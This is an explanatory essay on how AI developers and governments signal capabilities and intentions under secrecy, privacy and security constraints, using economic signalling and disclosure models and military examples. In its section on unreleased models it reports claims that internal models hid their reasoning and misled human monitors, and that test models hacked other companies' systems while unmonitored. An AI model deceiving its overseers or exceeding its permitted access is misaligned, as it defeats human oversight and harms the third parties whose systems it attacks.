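# Transparency trade-offs in AI signalling: revealing capabilities and intentions under privacy and security constraints

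## Signals, and the reasons for keeping things secret

In AI governance, signalling is how a company or government lets others judge what its AI systems can do and how it intends to use them. The idea comes from economics and international relations, where researchers have long studied how one party can convince another of something only the first party knows. With AI, the convincing evidence is often dangerous or private. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, can prove that a model finds security flaws by publishing the flaws, but attackers will read them too. It can prove what it trained a model on by disclosing the training data, but competitors would like to copy that data, and it may contain people's personal details. A government can show that it keeps a military programme within limits by admitting foreign inspectors, but they may learn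 where the programme is weak.

A signal is an act or statement from which an observer infers something the sender knows and the observer does not. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Spence (1973) studied employers who cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. He used "signal" for features the applicant can change, such as education, and "index" for fixed ones, such as age. AI developers send signals whether they mean to or not. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) counts any observable output of a company as a possible signal, including its silences and its willingness to accept an independent audit. Rosenstock argues that declarations of good intent do not qualify on their own, because they are informative only if the companies that make them also reliably behave well.

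Disclosure means giving information to a particular audience, which may be the public, a regulator, an auditor or a rival. Verification means checking a claim without relying on the claimant's word, as when an outside laboratory runs its own tests on a model. Leakage is any information a disclosure reveals beyond the claim the sender wanted to support. Disclosures that are harmless separately can leak information together. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which set the Obama administration's rules for classifying US government information, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone. Similarly, a developer that publishes its chip purchases one month and its electricity contracts the next could give a rival a fair estimate of its next training run.

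### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that costs the sender the same, usually nothing, whether it is true or false. It can still be informative when the sender has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job-seeker, Sally, and an employer that wants able people in a demanding job and less able people in an undemanding one. Suppose first that Sally wants the job that suits her. If she is able, she gets 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other; if she is less able, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the other. The employer can ask her which she is, because she has no reason to lie. Now suppose that the demanding job is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability. She will say that she is able in either case, so the employer learns nothing from her answer.

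If Sally wants to seem somewhat more able than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she can't do, rough statements can still inform the employer where precise ones cannot, because rough statements only let her exaggerate by more than she wants to. Wolitzky (2024) gives the general rule in *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course, which is that talk can carry information when the two parties' interests are partly aligned, but carries none when the sender wants the same response whatever the truth. A developer that warns a software maintainer about a flaw is close to the honest Sally, since the developer and the maintainer both want the flaw fixed, whereas a developer that assures customers its model is safe is closer to the Sally who wants the demanding job regardless of her ability.

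When talk fails to convince, a costly signal may work. Such a signal costs more to send if the sender's claim is false, so sending it is evidence that the claim is true. Spence called this difference in cost the critical assumption of his hiring model. A high cost alone is not enough, because unless the signal costs better applicants less, everyone facing the same wages will invest in it in the same way and the employer cannot tell them apart.

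Spence illustrated signalling with two groups of workers, one with a productivity of 1 and the other with a productivity of 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches some threshold y* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers choose not to reach the threshold if 1 > 2 − y*, and more productive workers choose to reach it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever y* lies between 1 and 2. The outcome then confirms the employer's belief that people who reach the threshold are more productive, even though education does not raise productivity in this model. The arrangement is also wasteful, since raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 increases the productive workers' costs without giving the employer any new information.

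### Capability and intention

Claims about capability concern what a system can do, while those about intention concern what its owner will do with it. Governments have sometimes cared far more about intention. According to military scholars quoted in Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, President Kennedy's central question in the Cuban Missile Crisis was how far the Soviet Union would go, which he could not learn by counting the missiles on the island.

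*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) makes claims about both capability and intention. It reports that the model, built by the AI company Anthropic, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. An outsider with access to the model could check this now. The paper also says that Anthropic would release the model first to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, so that defenders could start repairs before similar models became widely available. Outsiders can watch whether the company keeps to this plan, but they can't find out in advance by testing the model.

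Capabilities and intentions need different evidence. Spence noted that a characteristic can be a signal for one kind of job and not for another, because the difficulty of acquiring it may depend on one ability and not on another. A developer whose model is weak can't produce a working demonstration of an attack, so such a demonstration separates strong models from weak ones. But it is no easier for a well-meaning developer to produce than for an ill-meaning one, so it isn't evidence of purpose, and it may alarm people the developer hoped to reassure. Capability is also easier to prove than to rule out, since one success proves that a model can do something but no number of failures quite proves that it can't.

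### When leakage silences the careful developer

Suppose trust is worth 10 units to an AI developer, and observers will trust any developer that submits to a demanding outside audit. The audit's burden, on the same scale, is 6 for a careful developer, mostly in staff time, and 14 for a careless one, which has a great deal to repair or hide before the auditors arrive. The careful developer would gain 4 overall and the careless one would lose 4, so only the careful one takes the audit, and observers are right to trust it.

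If some of what the auditors see reaches competitors or attackers, either developer loses another 5 by being audited. The careful developer would now lose 11 to gain 10, so it declines the audit. The careless one, which would now lose 19, was already declining. Observers see two developers that decline the audit and cannot tell which is careful, although neither has become more or less careful.

Put generally, let V be the value of trust, C and L the signalling cost and the leakage cost for the careful developer, and C′ and L′ the same costs for the careless one. Only the careful developer signals when

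C + L < V < C′ + L′

This is Spence's condition with losses from leakage included. It holds when signalling is worthwhile for an honest sender (the left half) but not for an imitator (the right half). The table shows four cases, all with C = 6 and C′ = 14.

| Leakage cost (careful / careless) | Total cost (careful / careless) | Who signals if trust is worth 10 | Values of trust at which only the careful developer signals |
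| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 / 0 | 6 / 14 | careful only | 6 to 14 |
| 5 / 5 | 11 / 19 | neither | 11 to 19 |
| 5 / 0 | 11 / 14 | neither | 11 to 14 |
| 9 / 0 | 15 / 14 | neither | none |

Leakage that costs both developers the same amount shifts the range of rewards for which the audit distinguishes them upwards, without narrowing it. A bigger reward for trust, say 12, would make the careful developer willing to pay for the audit again. Equal leakage can even help. If trust were worth 16 and nothing leaked, both developers would pay for the audit, so it would not distinguish them. With a leakage cost of 5 for each, only the careful developer would still pay for it.

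Leakage is a worse problem when it hurts the careful developer more. The range of rewards for trust at which only the careful developer signals then shrinks from the bottom, and it disappears once that developer's extra loss exceeds 8, the original gap between 14 and 6. If the extra loss were 9, for example, only the careless developer would volunteer at a reward between 14 and 15, and observers who caught on would stop treating the audit as good news. This is plausible because a detailed account of a model's safeguards helps an attacker only where there are safeguards to get around, and a company that has built none has none to reveal.

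The numbers are invented, and real developers cannot value trust so precisely. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, forecasts a similar pattern in practice. It judged that voluntary information-sharing between AI laboratories and the US government will probably be insufficient as the costs of providing transparency rise (CNAS, 2025).

### Four good reasons to conceal, and a bad one

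How large the leakage cost is, and who bears it, depends on why the information is sensitive.

National security is the reason for secrecy that governments state most formally. Under Executive Order 13526, an official may classify information only if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the official can identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that bear on national security. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data but exempts systems built for national security and defence, according to *When Courts Become the Regulator*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker. This kind of secrecy is meant to protect a country's population, and the state decides on their behalf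 what to keep secret.

Restricting who can use a model is different from keeping information about it secret. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that government pressure over security led OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners at first. A company can restrict access this way and still tell regulators a good deal about what the model does, which Chatham House considers critical information for them.

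Security against attackers is a narrower reason for secrecy, and often a temporary one. When Carlini and colleagues described the software flaws that Anthropic's model had found, over 99% of them were still unrepaired, so the researchers withheld the details. They conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Withholding the details protected everyone who runs the affected software, most of whom have no connection with Anthropic, but the reason for keeping each flaw secret ends once it is repaired.

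The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason to withhold details of an unrepaired flaw, which attackers could use directly, but a much weaker reason to withhold a general description of how a company tests its models. Hall, Mundahl and Park, computer scientists at New York University, note that security researchers have for decades opposed "security by obscurity", the idea that hiding how a system works protects it from attack.

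Trade secrets protect the company that holds them. In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued California over its training data law, AB 2013, arguing that the company's training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, declined to halt enforcement. According to Jones Walker, he found the trade-secret claim too general. He decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which leaves open whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports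 California. In its case summary, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it accuses large developers of gatekeeping information that people need as consumers and citizens.

Both sides of that dispute may be right about the facts. A dataset's secrecy can make it commercially valuable even when the public has good reason to know about it. It is harder to tell how much of that value a summary would destroy. A company has not answered that question unless it can say which entry in the summary would hurt it.

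Keeping personal information private protects people who usually have no say in what gets disclosed. AB 2013, for example, requires a developer to state whether its datasets contain personal information, but not to publish the information itself. The public learns that the data may raise privacy concerns, and the people in it lose no further privacy.

This difference in who is protected matters because the worked example counted only the developer's own losses. A company may give up its trade secrets if it thinks the trust it gains is worth the loss, but it has no such right over a stranger's medical history or the safety of someone else's server. When leaks harm third parties, and neither law nor conscience makes the developer count that harm, it is likely to disclose too much rather than too little, because it loses little itself.

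A fifth reason for secrecy is to avoid embarrassment, which protects only the people responsible. In the US, Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. It also bars them from classifying information to restrain competition. The private sector has no equivalent rule, and the whole purpose of a trade secret is to keep a competitive edge.

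A company that did badly on a safety test can conceal its embarrassment by calling the result commercially sensitive, and some results are. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI models, lets developers redact (remove material from) the documents they must publish. The law firm ZwillGen lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security among the permitted grounds. A blacked-out paragraph looks the same whichever ground the company had in mind. The classification order's requirement that an official be able to describe the damage is a sensible test here, since embarrassment is hard to describe as a harm to anyone else, but it works only if someone other than the party withholding the information hears the description.

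### The CSET brief

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner combined these ideas and applied them to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They worried that governments and companies racing to deploy AI would misread one another and escalate by accident, and they proposed costly signals as a neglected remedy. Their definition differs slightly from Spence's, in which the applicant bears the cost when sending the signal. *Decoding Intentions* defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will make the sender lose politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down, and sorts such signals into four kinds by how and when those losses occur. This definition suits claims about intention. A government's promise of restraint is not yet false when it is made, so sincere and insincere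 governments differ in what they expect to lose later.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also described the difficulty that the worked example quantifies. They wrote that costly signals bring tensions between transparency for the sake of signalling and norms around privacy and security. Rival states face a related problem, called the transparency–security trade-off, in which monitoring strong enough to prove compliance may also weaken the monitored side. According to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, whether to show a capability is only part of the sender's decision, and how they show it and through which channel also matter.

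The separating condition suggests why that could be right. Form and channel can change the leakage cost without changing the cost of the audit itself. In the earlier example, the careful developer stayed silent because disclosing the audit cost 11 and the trust it would gain was worth only 10. If it shows the same audit to a regulator in confidence, and the leakage cost falls from 5 to 2, the total cost falls to 8, so disclosure is worthwhile if the regulator's trust is also worth 10. But the developer may value a regulator's trust less than the public's, and if that trust is worth only 7, it will still stay silent.

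The brief has no measurements to settle which of these outcomes is usual. It rests on a review of scholarly literature and on case studies of military AI, US government signalling about democratic values in AI, and companies' releases of large language models. It also warns that companies may assess the costs of a signal differently from governments, or from firms in other countries, so an observer who misjudges the sender's costs will misread even a well-chosen signal.

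## What observers infer when a developer says nothing

Observers in the audit example learned nothing from silence, because both kinds of developer declined. But when developers have test results ranging from poor to excellent, and observers know this, observers can learn nearly as much from silence as from publication. They learn less when publishing is costly, or when some developers have a good reason to keep quiet and observers can't tell which ones.

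### The unravelling argument

Two economists, Sanford Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), worked out the basic argument for sellers who know how good their products are. It applies equally to AI developers with safety scores. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and developers are spread evenly over that range. Observers rate a developer at its score if it publishes one, and otherwise at the average score of all the developers that stay silent. The argument then needs five premises:

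- Each developer knows its own score, and observers know that it does.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- A developer can withhold its score but cannot publish a false one, perhaps because outsiders can rerun the test.
- Every developer wants the highest rating it can get.
- Observers notice silence and think about who would choose it.

Suppose nobody publishes. Observers rate everyone at 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. That leaves a silent group between 0 and 50 with an average of 25, so a developer with a score of 40, which was previously better off silent, now publishes too. The average drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish. Observers who follow this reasoning can infer the outcome immediately, because in any silent group with differing scores, the best member is above the group's average and does better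 by publishing.

If all five premises held, governments would hardly need to require disclosure. A rule against lying would be enough, because developers would disclose to avoid what observers would infer from their silence. Without such a rule, every developer would claim 100, and observers would learn nothing from the claims.

Rosenstock points out that a signal's meaning depends as much on the messages the sender did not send as on the one it did, and that sender and receiver need a shared understanding of what the possible messages are. A customer who has never heard of a biosecurity test can't hold a missing result against a developer. Silence can even be good news by convention. In Rosenstock's model, two parties who both want the truth to get across do best to use the message that is harder to send for the rarer event. If developers normally report accidents and say nothing otherwise,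 observers will take silence to mean that there was no accident, so a developer that has had one gains by staying silent.

### When publishing is costly

Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), dropped the premise that publishing is free. Suppose it costs every developer 10 points, because some of what it publishes helps competitors or attackers. Let t be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and silence. Publishing leaves it with t − 10. If it stays silent, observers place it among developers with scores from 0 to t, whose average is t/2. So

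t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20.

A developer with a score of 30 is left with 20 if it publishes and gets 10 if it doesn't, so it publishes. One with a score of 15 would be left with 5, so it stays silent. Silence is still bad news, but milder than before, and observers can no longer tell a score of 19 from a score of 1. Developers publish only if their score is more than twice the points they lose by publishing. The lower half stay silent if they would lose 25 points, and all of them do if they would lose 50, in which case observers learn nothing from silence.

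This assumes that leakage harms every developer equally. If it harms careful developers more, as the previous section suggested it might, some of the best developers could stay silent along with the worst.

### When some developers are not allowed to speak

Ronald Dye studied a different obstacle in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model, investors do not know whether a company's managers have any news to disclose. The arithmetic is the same if the managers have news but are not allowed to disclose it, so the model also applies to developers that real security rules prevent from publishing.

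Suppose publishing is free again, but a share q of developers is barred, whatever their scores, and observers cannot tell which ones. Two sorts of developer are now silent. The barred ones have an average score of 50. The others are free to publish but score below some threshold t; they average t/2 and make up a share (1 − q)t/100 of all developers. A free developer is indifferent when its own score equals the average of the whole silent group:

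t = [50q + (1 − q)(t/100)(t/2)] / [q + (1 − q)(t/100)]

If half of developers are barred, the factors of one half cancel, leaving t + t²/100 = 50 + t²/200. This rearranges to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t is about 41. If a fifth are barred, the equation becomes 0.2t + 0.008t² = 10 + 0.004t², or t² + 50t − 2,500 = 0, and t is about 31. If a share q is barred, t = 100√q/(1 + √q).

| Share of developers barred | Free developers stay silent below | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of the silent that could have spoken |
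| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 31 | 45% | 55% |
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |

Genuine secrecy therefore helps developers with something to hide. If no developer were barred from publishing its score, one with a score of 25 would have to publish it. When a fifth are barred, that developer can stay silent and observers will rate it 31. Barred developers with good scores are worse off, since one that would have earned 90 is also rated 31. This rating matches the silent group's average score but is wrong for nearly every developer in the group.

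A few developers who are barred from publishing give cover to many who could publish. If only one developer in a hundred is barred, ten in a hundred stay silent, and nine of those ten could have published. When a fifth of developers are barred and the rest face a publishing cost of 10, the threshold rises to about 42, higher than either obstacle produces alone.

### What developers leave out

Developers disclose far less than the 1981 argument predicts. The most systematic evidence comes from an annual index of how much companies reveal about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release.

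The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven reported on their own flagship model, and the team compiled reports for six others from public documents. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest the result or add information, which raised their scores by nearly ten points on average. A company earns a point for publishing an item, whether or not the item reflects well on the model.

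The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall from 58 is hard to interpret. Only 9 of the 100 indicators were the same as the year before, 55 were new, and the researchers had made several of the old ones stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This matters because the reports the researchers compiled scored about half as much as those companies wrote themselves.

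Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points, and some withheld details they had published before. In 2024 AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither gave this information in 2025. So disclosure did fall somewhat, though the headline figure can't show by how much. The scores also describe models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which newer ones have since replaced.

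Companies may withhold different information for different reasons. Wan and colleagues observe that companies disclosed the least about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most. Shame is an unlikely reason, since a huge training run is something to boast about, although its electricity bill and carbon emissions may not be. A disclosure cost like Verrecchia's fits better, because the researchers suggest that companies regard their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage. For training data, they point to copyright lawsuits, which make it expensive to disclose what a model was trained on.

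Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results can expose a company to lawsuits. One would expect this pattern if companies publish good news and withhold bad news. But the indicator doesn't distinguish a company that tested for risks and hid the results from one that never tested, which is the uncertainty Dye studied. Neither case is reassuring, though only in the first does the company know of a problem.

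Sometimes a developer omits a whole document. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2, listing the kinds of harmful request it had considered, but published none for Llama 4. When a report is late, people have to guess why until it appears, and by then many customers may have adopted the model. Observers can infer nothing about the latest model from the delay if the company always reports a month after release, but they have more reason to wonder if it usually reports on release day.

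Audiences also differ in how much notice they take of silence. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues think these customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into their own products, whereas ordinary consumers have less use for a list of data sources. If few customers penalise silence, the process that should force companies to disclose never starts. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the table. The researchers guess that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

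None of this shows whether the silent companies are less safe, since the Index records what they published, not what they know. The Index may be most useful to observers for its list of indicators, which they can use to see what a company hasn't published. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has more recently shared the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and OpenAI suggested that it could help people follow and pace progress. The measure may well be useful, but OpenAI chose it, and observers without a list of the alternatives would not know what OpenAI had left out.

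### Models that outsiders have never seen

The Index covers released models. Outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists, in which case they cannot infer anything from the absence of its test results.

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published claims from inside Anthropic and OpenAI about their internal models. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Axios cited more than two dozen sources, who said that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. They said that in some tests, staff had found the systems difficult or even impossible to control. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some sources thought the companies could fix the problem, others wanted training to stop, and there was also a debate about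 keeping future models for internal use only.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. In the replies these outlets reported, neither company confirmed or disputed the claim that models had hidden their reasoning.

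The missing denial is only weak evidence that the claim is true. If the claim were false and the companies could easily prove it, then by the unravelling argument they would. But proving it would mean releasing test records from unreleased models, which companies have reason to avoid, and a company that never discusses such models will respond the same way whether a claim is true or false. The sources are better evidence, because they work close to the systems and could lose their jobs, but they are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Two dozen of them are enough to establish that the worry is widespread, but not how often the tests went wrong.

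OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed gaps in their testing safeguards after their models had broken into other companies' systems. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), an article for Fortune, reports OpenAI's admission that it had deliberately left its safeguards off for the evaluation from which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic likewise said that its Claude models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing.

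Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, concluded from these incidents that the safety tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model. He did not link this to a particular published test. If he is right, a company can publish every result it promised and still mislead, because the tests cover the model customers receive, while the company may already have run it for months with fewer safeguards.

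### Judging a plea of security

Companies increasingly explain why they are withholding something. Anthropic gave the same sentence for 27 of the Index's 100 indicators, describing the information as proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons. It said that details of its training data could help attackers plant corrupted material in it, and that details of computing power and architecture could expose trade secrets and aid reverse engineering. It also argued that an exact figure for computing power, combined with the model's size, its architecture and a summary of its data, could help bad actors work out further details.

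Google's argument resembles the rule that lets US officials classify a compilation of individually harmless items. It is a sound reason not to publish all of those details together, but it does not explain why Google withheld the computing figure when it was also withholding the model's size and architecture. Outsiders already estimate the computing power behind leading models, so an observer would want to know how much an exact figure would improve a rival's estimate.

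Computer security has a long history of similar arguments. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the opposition to secrecy back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher system should remain safe even if the enemy stole it. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on secrecy, because hiding a flaw doesn't fix it and stops people who might have reported it from doing so. Security researchers commonly tell the maker about a flaw first and the public only after there has been time to repair it. Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix the bugs promptly.

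AI models don't fit this tradition neatly. A cipher system's design can be public because the secrecy lies in a key, which the owner can change if somebody steals it. An AI developer has to protect the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Whoever has the weights has the model's abilities, and the developer can't change the weights in a stolen copy.

AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often trace an ordinary bug to a few lines of code, but a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards may work in many variations, and retraining may stop only some of them. The developer may therefore have to keep the trick secret for as long as the model is in use, rather than for the few weeks an ordinary bug would need. Some test results, such as a model's explanation of how to make a virus more infectious, would be harmful to publish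 even if the developer had already fixed the model.

The case for secrecy is also weaker because an attacker may not need a description of the system's design. Hall and colleagues note that people cannot take many deep-learning systems apart and have to reason about them from their inputs and outputs. An attacker with a customer account can do the same.

Security is therefore as good a reason for withholding weights and hazardous answers as for withholding unrepaired flaws, but a much weaker reason for withholding the number of tests, who ran them or whether the model passed. A short description can be harmless even where full details would not be. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues judged that a description at this level of detail reduces security little or not at all. Some of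 the companies published the information only because the Index asked for it, so evidently no binding security rule had stopped them from publishing it earlier.

Comparing a silent company with more open competitors may not reveal much about why it is silent. IBM published everything the Index asked about data and computing power, but it says a model in its Granite 3 family cost about $10 million in total. Its figures may be little help in copying the most advanced systems, so a company that builds those systems could lose more by answering the same questions.

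Comparing a company's disclosures over time is more revealing. In the calculation above, the barred developers averaged 50 because a genuine bar applies to good and bad results alike. If a company publishes its score on a hacking test when the score is reassuring and cites security when it isn't, the company is probably withholding the score because it is bad. The pattern could still be innocent, since a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous to describe at about the time it becomes real. A developer can avoid the suspicion by announcing before the test which results it will publish.

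A developer can also let someone check its reasons for staying silent. Suppose a trusted inspector could certify every developer that is barred from disclosing. Observers would rate the certified developers at 50, the average for all developers, instead of 41 or 31. They could no longer mistake the rest for barred developers, so silence would unravel as it did at the start. A developer with a genuine secret therefore has something to gain from inspection, and refusing would count against it unless the inspection risked leaking the secret.

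The Index applies a modest version of this idea by generally awarding the point when a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about what the contract requires. Laws can make companies justify what they redact, and outside investigators can say whether a company cut anything from their findings. These checks can be useful even if they miss some cases. If a fifth of developers were barred from disclosing, and the inspector certified enough of them that only one in a hundred uncertified developers was barred, the threshold for silence would fall from 31 to 9.

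## Revealing a capability while withholding how it works

In the models of Verrecchia and Dye, a developer either publishes its score or stays silent. Real developers and governments can also show what a system does without revealing how it works. Armed forces have done this for longer than AI companies, because some of their best weapons stop working once an enemy understands them.

### Weapons that work only while secret

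Some military capabilities, unlike tanks, stop working once the enemy learns how they work. Green and Long (2017) study these "clandestine capabilities" in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. One example is the alleged American use of cyber and electronic techniques to disable North Korean missiles before launch. The techniques exploit vulnerabilities in the missiles, which North Korea could fix if it knew what they were.

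In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks, but a rogue American general orders an attack before the Soviets have told anyone about it. The machine couldn't deter him because he didn't know it existed. A government with a clandestine capability can announce it without proof, but its rival will probably not believe a claim the government could make just as easily if it were false. Demonstrating the capability is more convincing, but may show the rival how to build a countermeasure that stops it from working and so from deterring. Robert Work, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, summed up the Pentagon's policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

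That leaves open which capabilities belong in which group. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020), the two political scientists find that states are more likely to reveal a capability under two conditions: something else could do the same job, and the rival's ability to respond is in doubt. One can write the reasoning as an inequality, though the notation here is not theirs. Let G be the political gain from revealing, M the military value of the secret, p the chance that revealing it leads the rival to a countermeasure, and r the fraction of M that the state could replace by other means. Revealing is then worthwhile if

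G > p(1 − r)M

Suppose M is 100 and G is 20. If the rival is 90% likely to find a countermeasure and nothing could replace the capability, the expected loss is 90, so the state should conceal it. If other means could replace four-fifths of the capability's value, the expected loss falls to 18 and revealing is just worthwhile, even though the rival is still 90% likely to counter it. Revealing is also worthwhile if the capability is irreplaceable but the rival has only a 10% chance of countering it, since the expected loss is then 10.

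Two American cases from the early 1980s show the extremes of concealing and revealing a capability. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. The programme would have been extremely valuable in a war, and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited cheaply, so the Americans kept it secret. But when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about what had happened. This disclosure risked less because other sources could supply similar intelligence and because, Green and Long suggest, the Soviet air-defence forces were too rigid a bureaucracy to overhaul their procedures in response.

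Their main case is submarine tracking. In the 1960s the US was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, and hid this for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. Then a spy ring told the Soviets, who developed countermeasures, and the US needed years to recover even part of its lost tracking ability. According to its abstract, *Conceal or Reveal?*, the political scientists' longer study of the contest, confirms that both conditions influenced what the US hid and showed.

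The spy ring is useful evidence because the Americans didn't choose when the disclosure happened. It confirms that they were right to fear a Soviet response, but it can't show how much deterrence they gave up by staying quiet, since nobody knows what the Soviets would have done if the Americans had told them openly in 1965. Green and Long also chose the case used to test their own theory.

A rival that can't defeat a capability may still copy it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised this risk of technology spreading, or diffusion, in an exchange with Green and Long (*Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020). Countries that were never the intended audience may copy the capability too, and merely learning that it is possible can save them years of doubt about whether to try. The first condition partly answers this objection, because a state loses little to imitators if the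 technology was about to spread anyway. The second doesn't, because a government that is slow to counter a weapon may still be quick to build its own. The losses from diffusion therefore need a separate term on the right of the inequality. For AI companies, whose rivals mostly want to match their models, this term is often the largest.

### Showing the effect and hiding the mechanism

In *Article Review 145*, James Holmes (2020) of the US Naval War College says he thinks the choice between concealing and revealing a capability arises partly from loose use of the word. He notes that the Pentagon defines a capability as the ability to complete a task under specified conditions, whereas people often use the word for the equipment. A navy could therefore reveal that it can hit ships precisely at a certain distance while hiding the technical data of the missile, its sensors and its fire-control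 system. It would benefit politically from revealing the ability and militarily from keeping the data secret. He adds that it is difficult to judge how much to say about a weapon without giving away too much.

The US seems to have managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that stealth worked but fed them misleading information about how. A 1988 CIA assessment found that the Soviets could better anticipate the threat and were possibly directing research at it, but found no evidence of a working Soviet countermeasure. Green and Long claim only that the campaign may have strengthened deterrence, and they draw partly on the account of one of its architects, who had an incentive to judge it favourably.

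Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, recommends that the US sometimes hint at weapons that don't exist, or reveal abandoned projects so that rivals waste money on them. He also warns that Chinese and Russian claims may be too good to be true. If every side follows his advice, none should believe the others' claims, and a state with a real capability will have to reveal more of it to convince anyone.

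Mahnken offers five criteria for deciding what to reveal. Three concern the rival's ability to respond: how its bureaucracy will react, how fast it can counter the capability and how much effort that will take. The other two are how much the capability matters to the rival and how soon the revealing state can take the next step. The last criterion applies well to AI, because a developer with a better model nearly ready has less to lose by showing what its current one can do.

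Observers can also mistake an impressive appearance for an ability. Holmes notes that Soviet warships of the Cold War looked formidable because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, but American ships, which looked dull because they stored missiles inside the hull, were far better designed. A demonstration that hides how a capability works is convincing only if it shows an effect that a sender without the capability would struggle to produce.

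### A flaw, a training method and a score

An intelligence agency that wants to use a software flaw has reason to conceal it, because the software's maintainer can repair it as soon as someone describes it. Even so, an agency that can easily find another thousand flaws could reveal one with little loss. An AI developer that wants the software repaired discloses the flaw so that the maintainer can fix it, and the danger is that attackers will learn of the flaw before users install the fix. This danger continues after the maintainer publishes the fix. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview only the public identifier of a known flaw and a reference to the code change that repaired it, and the model wrote working attacks.

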